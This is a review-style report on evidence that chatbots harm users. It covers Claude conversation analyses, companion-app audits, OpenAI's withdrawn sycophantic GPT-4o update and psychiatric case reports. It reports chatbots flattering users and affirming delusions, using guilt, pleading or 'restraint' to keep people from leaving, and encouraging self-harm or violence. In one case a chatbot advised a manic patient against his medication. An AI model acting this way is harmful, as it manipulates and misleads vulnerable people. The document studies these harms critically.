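### Distorted beliefs in conversations with Claude

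*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, looked more directly for harm by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest.

One rating was for "reality distortion potential", the potential for a conversation to lead the user to false beliefs. It was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. This category includes delusional reinforcement, in which a chatbot affirms and elaborates on a user's false beliefs, for example about a government plot. It also includes fabricated information, so not every case involved a delusion.

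The figure of one conversation in 1,300 is for potential reality distortion, though Tangermann, in *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens*, wrote that these conversations "led to" it. The study also didn't count cases of psychosis. "AI psychosis" is the press's name for delusions linked to chatbots and is not a diagnosis. The study found signs that a distortion had taken hold in fewer conversations, 0.048% or about one in 2,100. In some of these, users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most showed no regret and still held the belief.

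Sharma and colleagues think the true rate is probably higher, since people may act on a false belief without telling Claude. But the measured rate could also be too high, because a classifier that reads only the conversation can't check whether a neighbour really is following the user, and it might label an accurate complaint as a delusion.

The researchers also looked for conversations in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. The overall rate of the three problems depends heavily on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated as having moderate or severe potential for at least one of them, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. A companion app that nobody uses for programming could therefore have a much higher overall rate than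 Claude, even if it handled each kind of conversation as well as Claude does.

The distorted conversations resembled the feedback loop that Dohnány and colleagues proposed. Typically, a user looked for confirmation of a belief, Claude supplied it, and the user built on the answer. Flattery and agreement were the most common mechanism, and outright invention was rare. The most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling. Most groups of these conversations escalated as they went on. However, the researchers selected them because they contained distortion, so we can't infer from them how often a validating reply leads to escalation. Many users may drop a doubtful idea even after Claude agrees with it.

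Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. This supports the worry about training on user approval, although only some users rate conversations. In the same ratings data, such conversations appear to have become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude's behaviour or a change in who gives feedback could explain the increase.

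### Companion chats that users posted or donated

Most evidence from companion apps comes from users themselves. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) gathered 35,390 excerpts from conversations with Replika, which about 10,000 people had posted as screenshots on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. The researchers labelled 29.3% of the excerpts as containing harmful behaviour by the chatbot.

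That doesn't mean that 29% of conversations with Replika were harmful, because people post screenshots of chats that are funny, touching or shocking, and rarely of dull ones. Some users had deliberately provoked Replika, for instance by handing it an imaginary weapon to see what it would do. The label was also broad enough to include the claim that the French Open is a golf tournament.

The labelling adds further doubt, because GPT-4o probably applied the definitions of harm more loosely than the human coders did. Two people coded a random 2,000 excerpts and found harm in 454, or 22.7%. GPT-4o alone labelled the other 33,390. At the human coders' rate, the total would have been about 8,000 harmful excerpts instead of 10,371, and that gap is too large to be chance.

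The study is more useful for showing what can go wrong. Unwanted sexual advances made up 16.3% of the harmful cases, and some users reported that Replika continued after they had told it to stop. Another 13.2% involved disregard for the user's feelings. When one user said that their daughter was being bullied, Replika replied with a remark about it being Monday. In another exchange, it failed to recognise that a user was describing suicide and encouraged them. Misunderstandings like these are a different problem from flattery, and the newer models in today's companions may make fewer of them.

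Donated conversations are less selective than screenshots because people hand over a longer record. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that were only fictional roleplay. They looked for signs of emotional overreliance, meaning reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's independence. This concept is close to emotional dependence. At least one sign appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and visible harm appeared in 10.5% (12 conversations).

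Signs of overreliance were thus about six times as common as visible harm. They appeared in only about one in ten of the users' messages, scattered among ordinary talk. Nguyen and colleagues argue that safety tests which judge one reply at a time will miss such patterns. A reply that comforts a lonely person is unobjectionable on its own, but it can be one of a hundred that together encourage the person to avoid friends. However, the donors were volunteers from an earlier survey, and people with the most painful conversations may have kept them private.

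### Percentages and numbers of people

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people are in more than one group, so the three figures can't be added together.

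| Source | Unit | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | User in one week | Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | User in one week | Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | User in one week | Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversation | Severe potential to distort reality | 0.076% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversation | Signs that distortion occurred | 0.048% |
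| Zhang and colleagues | Posted Replika excerpt | Harmful chatbot behaviour | 29.3% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Donated conversation | Signs of overreliance | 63.2% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Donated conversation | Visible harm | 10.5% |

OpenAI's 0.07% and Anthropic's 0.076% measure different things, so their similarity doesn't mean they confirm each other. OpenAI counted people who seemed unwell, however ChatGPT replied. Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude's behaviour could mislead someone, whether or not the person was ill. A rate per person also can't be compared directly with a rate per conversation. If everyone had ten conversations a week, each with an independent 0.076% chance of severe distortion potential, about 0.76% of users would have at least one such conversation each week.

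ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time of OpenAI's estimate, so the number of people with possible psychosis or mania comes to

0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000.

In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) cite this figure of 560,000 people and caution that the automated analysis behind it may affect its validity. Psychosis and mania existed long before chatbots, and any group of 800 million people will include many who have them, so the figure is not a count of people ChatGPT has made ill.

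We can't estimate ChatGPT's effect from OpenAI's percentage without knowing the rate among similar people who don't use ChatGPT. If 0.07% of them also showed such signs in a given week, we would expect 560,000 cases among ChatGPT users even if ChatGPT made no difference. If the rate among non-users were 0.05%, we would expect 400,000 cases, leaving an excess of 160,000. If it were 0.10%, we would expect 800,000, and ChatGPT users would be showing such signs less often than similar non-users.

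Even a real excess wouldn't show what caused it. Mania can keep people awake and talking through the night, so the illness may lead them to use ChatGPT more. For a fair comparison, researchers would also need to detect illness the same way in both groups, which is difficult when one group has no chat logs.

If the number is roughly right, hundreds of thousands of people each week may be in a state where a careless reply could harm them, whatever made them ill.

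### What classifiers miss and what companies publish

Rare conditions are hard to count because even an accurate classifier can produce more false alarms than true cases when nearly everyone it checks is well. If 0.02% of users, or 160,000 people, truly showed signs of psychosis or mania, a classifier that catches 90% of them would find 144,000. If it also wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else, it would add about 400,000 false alarms. The total would be 544,000 people, or 0.07% of users, and only about a quarter would be true cases. OpenAI makes the same general point in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a rare disease, but its announcement doesn't give the classifier's error rates.

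When Anthropic checked its classifiers, more than 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. But a conversation that a person rated "moderate" and Claude rated "severe" counts as agreement, and the headline figure depends on the boundary between those two levels. The initial screening also discarded about one in ten of the conversations that deserved attention.

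Other cases never reach a classifier. Anthropic's classifier analyzed one conversation at a time, so it couldn't detect dependence that built up over months of separate chats. People who stop using a chatbot also disappear from the logs, so the analysis misses both the harm to someone who stops after a breakdown and the benefit to someone who stops because they have made friends.

The companies also decide what to count and when to publish. OpenAI released its estimates in an announcement that a new model had reduced undesirable replies by 65% to 80%. OpenAI itself defined an undesirable reply, with advice from clinicians, who agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of the replies they rated. Outsiders can't recalculate the figures without the private conversations. Another operator could find a worse rate and not publish it. Still, both companies have published unwelcome findings, such as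 users' preference for conversations that could distort their beliefs. They have also released the instructions for some of their classifiers, so other researchers can apply them to donated chats.

Operators could produce much stronger evidence than counts of troubled users. To test the effect of a new model, a company could release it to a random half of its users and compare how often signs of mania or dependence appeared in each half some weeks later. Phang and colleagues believe that users should be informed of experiments on their emotional wellbeing and opt in to them. This would protect people but limit the results to volunteers.

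## Product audits and company records on design for engagement

Chat logs show what a chatbot did, but not whether anyone at the company wanted it to. Product audits and company records are better evidence of that. In an audit, researchers test several apps in the same way and count each type of response. Company records become public through journalists, court cases and the companies' own announcements, and can show what a company measured and what it chose to release.

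### Goodbyes on companion apps

Goodbyes are useful to audit because the user wants to stop, while the operator may gain if they continue. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three collections, between 12% and 23% of conversations included a farewell such as "gtg" (got to go), as did more than half of the longest conversations.

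The researchers then audited six companion apps. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app. Two of the researchers read the 1,200 replies and almost always agreed on which ones used emotional pressure to keep the user talking.

These manipulative replies made up 59% of the replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The average for these five apps is 37.4%, compared with 43% in the first version of the paper. The sixth app, the wellbeing app Flourish, gave no manipulative replies, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

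Flourish's result suggests that companion apps don't have to discourage users from leaving. However, De Freitas has financial ties to the company that makes Flourish, so an audit by researchers without such ties would be more convincing.

The table shows the six tactics, with examples and each one's share of the 374 manipulative replies. The shares total more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. The last two columns come from experiments in which people received a reply of each kind.

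| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent after goodbye | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressing for an answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
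| Hinting at something to miss | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraining the user | "Grabs you by the arm" | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on with the conversation | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral reply, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 46 |

Of the 1,000 replies from the five apps, 246 were manipulative, not counting the 128 that used the most common and mildest tactic, remarks such as "You're leaving already?" A polite host might say the same to a guest, and the simulated users were leaving early, after only four exchanges.

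The audit can't show why the chatbots replied this way. The researchers say that the replies could come from training or developers' instructions, or could be an unplanned by-product, and that designers may not know how common they are. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and some replies may simply have suited the character's role. For example, a character that a user wrote as a jealous vampire might grab someone's arm.

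The differences between apps don't clearly match the operators' financial incentives either. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, which earns more when people stay longer. But among the five apps that used these tactics, PolyBuzz and Talkie had the two highest rates and Chai had the lowest.

### Effects of a reply that clings

De Freitas and colleagues tested the effects of these tactics in three experiments with 3,458 US adults in total, though the paper's summary gives the number as 3,300. In the first, 1,161 people talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes. The researchers then had them say goodbye, and the chatbot gave one of six scripted replies, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes.

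All five tactics kept people talking longer than the neutral reply did. The hint at "one more thing" worked best, raising the average number of further messages from 0.23 to 3.60. The paper's headline figure of "up to 14×" refers to this increase:

(3.60 − 0.23) / 0.23 ≈ 14.7.

The multiple is so large partly because almost nobody wrote anything after a neutral goodbye. Average time spent after the goodbye rose from 16 seconds to 98 seconds.

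After the conversation, people rated how much enjoyment, guilt, curiosity and anger they had felt when the reply appeared. Curiosity accounted for part of the effect of the "one more thing" reply. For every tactic, anger accounted for part of the increase in messages and words but not for the extra time, which suggests that angry people sent brief retorts. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the increase in messages, words or time.

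Those results are partly correlational, because the researchers assigned the replies people received but only measured their feelings. The second experiment, with 1,160 people, gives firmer evidence about enjoyment: the "one more thing" reply raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but left enjoyment unchanged. It worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so this tactic doesn't seem to need an established bond.

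The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. About 75% of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. One responded to a chatbot's plea to stay with "You take care of yourself too." Much of the extra engagement therefore came from people trying to leave politely.

In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional companion app and said what they would do next. They saw all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral reply. Pleading and restraint hurt the company most, raising people's intention to stop using the app by 24 to 28 points out of 100 and making them more inclined to warn others and to think the company deserved to be sued. Pressing for an answer had smaller effects.

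The hint at "one more thing" had no detectable negative effect on any of these measures, although it held people longest. A company afraid of losing customers might therefore remove the crudest tactics but keep the most effective one. However, the neutral reply in this experiment was a rather curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may have hidden a small negative effect.

These experiments show that the tactics can override a decision to leave, but they didn't measure wellbeing, so they don't show that the tactics make people lonelier or less happy. The participants were paid, had no earlier relationship with the companion, and said goodbye when told to. Someone who has confided in a companion for a year might feel guilt that these participants didn't. A single delay of a minute and a half does little harm, but losing sleep to such replies every night could do a lot.

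### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 offers a rare view of how a company chose a chatbot's personality. OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

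Several layers of testing failed to stop the release. The model generally did well on automated tests of its behaviour. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its published guidelines discouraged the behaviour. Staff were researching emotional reliance, but the company did not yet use that work in release decisions.

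OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users a new version of ChatGPT and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Engineers had produced many candidate versions, and one known internally as HH stood out, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation. Four employees said users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users, but OpenAI released it anyway.

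OpenAI's account supports part of this. The company says that it examines "usage patterns" in A/B tests and that it released the model because of positive signals from users who tried it. It doesn't specifically mention daily return rates. If the employees are right, OpenAI chose between finished versions partly by how often people returned. Even without training the model to bring people back, this would have favoured whatever did so, including flattery. Such selection would be a form of engagement optimisation, even if nobody intended to make a flattering chatbot.

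OpenAI conceded that overruling its testers was "the wrong call". It admitted that it hadn't announced the change properly, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that it hadn't made people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a primary focus. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, offer volunteers early access to new versions, and treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release even when the metrics are good.

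The withdrawal did not remove all of the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a version from March, which had gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company wanted to keep. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was referring partly to that version when he wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. GPT-5, which validated users less, replaced the March version as the default in August.

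This episode is good evidence of how OpenAI made decisions but weak evidence of harm. HH was fully available for only a few days, and the company's published account reports no measure of users' wellbeing, although the A/B test was an opportunity to collect one.

### Usage targets and safety warnings

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously. They report that OpenAI hired a company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, said this was controversial among colleagues who didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure of success.

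OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but at the time of the April update they were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Some staff had already been worried in 2020, when Replika was using OpenAI's technology and employees argued over whether to allow it. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

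In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition. According to four employees, he told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company values return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful.

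Her explanation is reasonable but incomplete. The makers of a calendar or a spreadsheet also want people to use it every day, and a target for daily users isn't a target for long conversations or emotional dependence. But return rates don't show whether people come back because the advice helped or because they can't cope without it. A company that relies on return rates needs a separate measure of harm, and the reporting suggests that OpenAI developed one late.

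The evidence about Character.AI consists mainly of allegations. Garcia (2025), whose son died by suicide after using the app, told the US Senate that the company designed its chatbots to keep children "endlessly engaged". She cited public reports that users average more than two hours a day with its characters. Heavy use is consistent with her claim, but it could also mean that people enjoy the app. Fortune (2026) reports that Character.AI and Google have settled her lawsuit and those of other families, so no trial in those cases will decide whether the company intended to keep children engaged in this way.

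A lawsuit against Meta by New Mexico's attorney general made some of the company's internal messages public. Creative Collaboration's *Court documents show Meta safety teams sent warnings about romantic AI conversations* (2026) describes messages in which safety staff objected to companion chatbots that adults and minors could use for explicit romantic conversations. According to the article, Meta's leaders knew of the risk and launched the chatbots without stronger controls. The messages did not include its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They are better evidence about how Meta handled warnings than about engagement, because the objections concerned sexual content, not how long people stayed. As the plaintiff, the attorney general also has reason to emphasise the most damaging messages.

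### When a companion changes or disappears

If people become attached to a chatbot, its operator can also hurt them by changing it. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind the chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka responded by tightening its age checks and removing erotic roleplay for users worldwide without warning, so companions that had flirted with their users now answered, "let's change the subject".

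*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in the weeks before and after the app removed erotic roleplay. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Most of that increase came from people posting more overall, as positive posts also rose, from 24 a day to 60. The negative share of all posts rose from roughly 25% to 38%. That share did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update, so the removal of erotic roleplay is the most likely cause.

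The team's surveys help explain the strength of the reaction. Among 101 users recruited from Replika forums, people felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a family member. Another 120 users rated the grief they would expect to feel after various losses, averaging 64 out of 100 for Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. These were enthusiasts, so the figures are weak evidence about casual users.

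In March, Luka responded to the complaints by letting people who had joined before February restore their old companions, but this didn't help newer users.

OpenAI faced similar anger in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed access to GPT-4o. Many users described the old model as a friend and its removal as a personal loss. Some found GPT-5 colder, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In October, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company let users choose a personality for ChatGPT, including a "friendly" one.

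The broadest study of such changes, *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, September 2026), compiled 30 cases from 19 platforms in which an operator altered, restricted or shut down a companion. The cases include Moxie, a robot for children aged five to ten, whose maker closed after a funding round collapsed. Operators made half of the changes at least partly for safety, legal or regulatory reasons. In 20 cases users received no adequate warning, and in 22 they received no practical help, such as a way to export their conversations.

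For 19 of these cases, Do and colleagues could analyse Reddit forums, using 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. Software estimated how many posts each day expressed anxiety, stress, loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. The researchers then modelled the logarithm of the odds that a post would express, for example, anxiety:

log-odds = baseline + trend + background + jump + change in trend.

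The background term tracks mood in forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to allow for events that affected everyone. The last two terms apply only from the day of the change. For anxiety, the average jump was 0.097, which means the odds of an anxious post rose by about 10% (e^0.097 ≈ 1.10).

The odds rose by about 12% for suicidal expression and 6% for stress. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts beforehand, a 12% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%, or two extra posts per thousand. The estimates are uncertain, and the one for suicidal expression is compatible with anything from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. Loneliness and depression showed no clear average increase.

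The effects varied with the type of change and whether the operator offered practical help. When a change removed something the relationship relied on, such as the model or romantic conversation, the increase in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% greater than after other changes. When the operator gave no practical help, the increase in loneliness was 49% greater than when it did. Some of these effects faded over the following two weeks. These comparisons are less certain than the overall result because there were only 19 cases.

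The study probably exaggerates the effect of a typical change. It included only changes that had provoked a documented negative reaction, except where users had lost access completely. Upset users may also have joined the forums while contented ones stayed away, which would raise the share of distressed posts even if nobody's health had worsened. And software that searches for particular words and phrases might mistake grief over a companion's "death" for a different kind of distress.

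Still, the Replika and cross-platform studies both found more distress immediately after operators changed the companions, which the users' own illnesses are unlikely to explain. This distress shows that people can come to depend on a product they don't control, but not that the companion was bad for them beforehand, since people also grieve for friends who did them good. A safety measure can therefore cause harm, which operators may be able to reduce by warning users and offering practical help. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss when they knew in advance that an interaction with an AI would end.

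### What users prefer and what companies intend

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states allege the company is working to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency, and that they cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

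A less sinister explanation is that companies make chatbots warm because people like them that way. Users in the A/B test preferred HH, and many protested when GPT-4o disappeared. Fortune (2025) reports that experts regard sycophancy as an industry-wide problem that would take substantial changes in training to solve. If companies with different business models all produce flattering chatbots by training on people's ratings, no secret plan at any one of them is needed to explain the flattery. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggested that a company could create attachment unintentionally, just by giving people the degree of warmth they like most.

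User preference explains the farewell replies less well, because people who received them said again that they wanted to leave, and the most effective reply didn't increase their enjoyment. Users' preferences can also conflict. People liked HH in brief trials, but many users complained about its flattery within days of its general release. A company that says it followed its users' preferences must therefore explain which ones it measured and when.

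Both explanations can be partly right. Staff may want to make a pleasant product, measure success by how often people return, and end up with a chatbot that some users find hard to leave. The harm to those users would be the same whether or not anyone intended it, but the remedy would differ. A company that hadn't noticed the problem might fix it once it measured wellbeing, while one that knew and profited would need outside pressure.

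Internal records could help distinguish these cases. In June 2026, New York's attorney general demanded OpenAI's data on user engagement and retention, its advertising business and its internal policies, according to Wang (2026) in *即将上市之际 OpenAI再收传票*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua citing *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI replied that it takes the attorneys general's concerns seriously and will work with them constructively. It would be strong evidence for the states' claim if the records showed that staff kept a feature after learning that it raised use and lowered wellbeing, and strong evidence against it if they showed that staff dropped such features even though this lost them daily users.

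## Case reports, patient records and court cases

The most serious harms linked to chatbots are delusions and deaths. Trials are usually too small to detect such events, so the evidence comes from doctors' accounts of single patients, searches of medical records, chat logs from people who felt harmed, and lawsuits.

### A manic episode and a transcript

Shah and Morrin, two psychiatrists in London, published an unusually detailed case report. Their patient was a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history. He had taken psilocybin (the drug in magic mushrooms), ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event, and then slept about five hours over six nights. His thoughts raced, and he came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected. He also talked to ChatGPT at length to make sense of what he had experienced on the drugs. His partner and a friend took him to hospital after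 about a week.

He later gave the psychiatrists a transcript, which runs from just after the drug use until he was in the emergency department. ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan, but it mostly affirmed his beliefs. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, its replies included "You're not crazy… you might be a prototype for what's next." When he asked what mania was, it answered that mania usually brings a loss of insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". The doctors who examined him found that his insight was limited mainly to knowing he couldn't sleep.

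The doctors prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic. He refused it, citing ChatGPT's advice against it. The hospital then detained him under mental health law. On the ward he accepted olanzapine, and staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. Over two weeks his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose beliefs faded. He later spent six weeks in a private hospital, where he was at first mildly manic. He stopped taking olanzapine against medical advice but still recovered.

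Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause and call any contribution from ChatGPT speculative. Lack of sleep can also bring on mania. His recovery doesn't show whether ChatGPT contributed, because in the same weeks he stopped taking drugs, slept, took medication and lost access to the chatbot.

His refusal of medication is the clearest sign of influence, because the transcript contains the advice and he cited it to his doctors. But he gave up the same drug weeks later, after his care plan had restricted chatbots, so he may have had other reasons. He says that years of using AI at home and at work had taught him to trust it, and that he began to ignore family, friends and doctors. He also reports that a different model, given the same prompt, suggested seeing a health professional, but this comparison is weak because the second model was not given the long conversation that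 came before.

### Other cases and the reviews that collect them

Several other case reports have the same difficulty. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old already being treated for a first episode of psychosis. Over six weeks, his symptoms improved little and he came to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot may have held back his recovery, or he may have turned to it because he was still ill.

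*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who came to hospital sleepless, confused and hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Over the previous three months she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, which had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and a racing heart, which can point to a physical illness, and her doctors investigated extensively.

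Reviews can make this literature look larger than it is. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 relevant articles, seven of them mainly about "AI psychosis". Six of those seven were purely conceptual, and the other tested chatbots on scripted messages from imaginary users. The review *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists numbered cases, but Case 21 is an expert commentary and Case 22 is a review of other studies.

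*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) took its cases from news stories, court documents and an earlier compilation that also drew on the press. The same few people can therefore appear in several reviews, so a reader who counts papers will overestimate the number of patients.

### Reports to a support group

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) draws on more accounts, though they are much less detailed. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, collected reports through an online form. The researchers analysed 185 of them, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others close to users.

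Clinicians judged that 102 reports described delusions, more often grandiose than persecutory. In 50 of those, the chatbot affirmed the person's beliefs. More than half of all reports mentioned social isolation, a third a relationship breakdown and 17% losing a job, and four reports described a death by suicide.

Only 32% of the reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but this doesn't show that most of these people had been well, because the form for relatives and friends had no question about earlier diagnoses. Among users who reported on themselves, 55% had one. The form for relatives and friends did include a direct question about isolation, which may help explain why the share reporting isolation differed by 54 percentage points between the two groups.

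The clinicians often disagreed about what these short accounts meant. Their agreement was 0.52 on whether delusions were present and 0.35 on whether a mental illness was new, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Where people gave a date, most of the harm had begun between April and September 2025. OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o that April, but the form opened in August, so people may have been reporting recent experiences.

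### Chat logs from 19 people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the conversations of the 19 people whose messages Mehta and colleagues used to test the feedback loop. The team, based mainly at Stanford University, defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be conscious, and used a Google model to label all 391,562 messages.

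The chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70% of their messages. They attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of messages and presented themselves as having feelings or consciousness in 21%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages.

Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. This is consistent with the worry that affection keeps people talking, but people already absorbed in a conversation may be both more romantic and slower to leave.

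Two researchers checked by hand every message that the software had labelled as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 suicidal messages and 82 about violence. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of the suicidal messages, and encouraged or enabled self-harm after about 10%. They discouraged violence after only 17% of the messages about it. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged violence, 17% in one passage and one third in another. Either would be alarming, but 82 messages from at most 19 people can't show how chatbots usually respond.

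In the same check, 51 (38%) of the 133 messages that the software had labelled as violent were not violent. Across all the labels, the software agreed with the human majority 78% of the time.

Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusion and had no comparison group of ordinary users. Flattery may therefore be just as common in conversations that do no harm. If a chatbot flatters everyone in 70% of its messages, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people lost touch with reality and most other users did not.

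### Searches of patients' records

Medical records partly avoid this selection, because clinicians write notes about patients whether or not anyone blames a chatbot. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a study in which the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues searched 10.7 million notes from one Danish region of about 1.4 million people. The notes covered all 53,974 patients who had contact with the region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025.

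The team searched for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", plus ten ChatGPT-generated variants of each, such as "chatbox" and "ChatGBT". The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two team members independently read every note and settled disagreements by discussion.

The notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from chatbot use. The most common possible harms were delusions (11 patients), suicidality or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). Other patients appeared to use chatbots compulsively to relieve obsessions, or appeared to become more manic. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

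Notes compatible with harm were found for 38 of 53,974 patients, or 0.07%, but this is not the rate of harm. Clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots, and the search would miss a note that mentioned only Gemini or Replika. If clinicians had recorded only one harmful case in ten, the true number would be 380 patients, or 0.7%. The figure could also be too high, because a note compatible with harm doesn't show that the chatbot caused any. The 53,974 patients also include people who never used a chatbot, so the percentage is not a rate among users. Relevant notes became more frequent over time, but chatbot use and clinicians' awareness of it also increased.

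In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search with a narrower target, using records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee up to April 2026. Among 215,712 patients, they found 73 who had a psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI in their records. Chatbot use appeared to have worsened psychosis in 28 of them. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of a chatbot, and 17 had used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes.

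The 28 patients make up 0.013% of the total. Bergson and colleagues say this figure converges with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The comparison is weak because OpenAI counted users who seemed unwell in one week, while the Vanderbilt team counted patients whose doctors had noted a connection with chatbot use at some point in more than three years.

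### Whether the illness came first

Sceptics can argue that these people were already ill or had taken drugs, and that their chatbot use was coincidental. Someone in the early stages of psychosis often sleeps badly, withdraws from friends and looks for explanations of strange experiences, and a chatbot can supply those explanations at any hour.

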